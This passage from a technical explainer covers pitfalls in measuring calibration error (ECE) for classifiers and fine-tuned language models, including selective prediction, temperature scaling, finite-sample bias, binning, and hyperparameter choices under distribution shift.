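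where $h(x)$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $c(x)$ the actual frequency of class 1 at that prediction. By the Brier split, this expression is the calibration error again, apart from a constant. The second bound therefore adds no information about accuracy. With two equally common classes, a classifier that outputs 50% for every input has no calibration error and satisfies both bounds, and it is no better than a coin toss. (For a label that is 0 or 1, the constant should be the share of 1s. The value 1 is right for several classes with the squared errors summed over all of them. The slip weakens the second bound but doesn't make it false if the first one holds.)

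### Selective prediction

We can also test whether confidence is informative by letting the model answer only the questions on which it is most confident and measuring its accuracy on those. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Among each model's 50 most confident answers, the first model has 45 right and the second has 30. A person who handles the other 50 questions would much prefer the first model, even if the second has a lower ECE.

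Selective prediction depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. With two options, temperature scaling can't change that ranking, so any improvement in it must come from something else. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the ranking. For example, if one question has logits of 3, 2, –10 and –10 and another has logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the model's confidence at a temperature of 1 is 73% on the first question and 87% on the second. At a temperature of 5, it is 51% and 38%, which reverses the order.

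Accuracy also affects this test. If both models must answer every question, the more accurate one scores better no matter how poorly it ranks its answers, so a fair comparison also needs the best curve each model could achieve at its own accuracy. The test also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A model that assigns 99.9% confidence to its right answers and 99.0% to its wrong ones ranks them perfectly but is still badly overconfident.

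### Errors in ECE itself

Some differences in ECE are neither accuracy nor confidence but artefacts of the measure. A finite test set gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE, because the share of correct answers in each group varies by chance and the absolute value turns every deviation into an error. In a group of $n$ predictions with true accuracy $p$, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

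Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured ECE of about 8 points on 300 test questions, if its accuracy were 70% and the questions were spread evenly over 15 confidence groups. With 7,500 questions, the figure would be about 1.6 points. An uneven spread changes these figures, but a comparison on a few hundred questions can't establish that one method's ECE is two points lower than another's.

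The bias is largest for well-calibrated models. If a model's true gap is 20 points in every group, chance moves the measured gaps above and below 20, and the deviations roughly cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model, any chance deviation counts as error. A small test set might show a perfect model at 8% and a poor one at 20%, which understates the difference between them.

Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose a group contains predictions at 94% confidence, of which 98% are correct, and an equal number at 100% confidence, of which 96% are correct. The group's average confidence and accuracy are both 97%, so it adds nothing to ECE, although both halves are off by four points. In an overconfident model, most predictions fall into the top group, and ECE then amounts to average confidence minus accuracy. The Llama models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA were an extreme case, with an ECE nearly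 equal to their error rate.

### Settings chosen on familiar data

Choosing a different checkpoint, temperature or mixing coefficient can also change ECE by more than switching methods does. In Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments, plain LoRA's ECE under shift was about a third lower in the run with a better-chosen stopping point. If researchers tune one method's stopping point and not another's, the difference in ECE may reflect the tuning.

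Choosing the setting with the lowest measured ECE also biases that measurement downward, because the lowest value is partly due to chance. Measuring ECE again on fresh data of the same kind corrects this bias but doesn't show whether the setting suits unfamiliar data. Choosing CLIP's mixing coefficient by ECE on ImageNet had this second problem.

The study of 31,000 networks by Wenzel and colleagues found the same weakness on a much larger scale. They correlated each measure on familiar data with the same measure on unfamiliar data, and calibration had the lowest correlation. The relationship between calibration and accuracy also changed from task to task. Better calibration went with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data in one collection of wildlife photographs, but with lower accuracy in a collection of satellite images.

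Calibration on one unfamiliar data source was the best predictor of calibration on another. When there was no second source, artificially corrupted copies of the familiar test images were a useful substitute. They helped little in predicting most measures, but they were clearly more informative about calibration than the clean images were.
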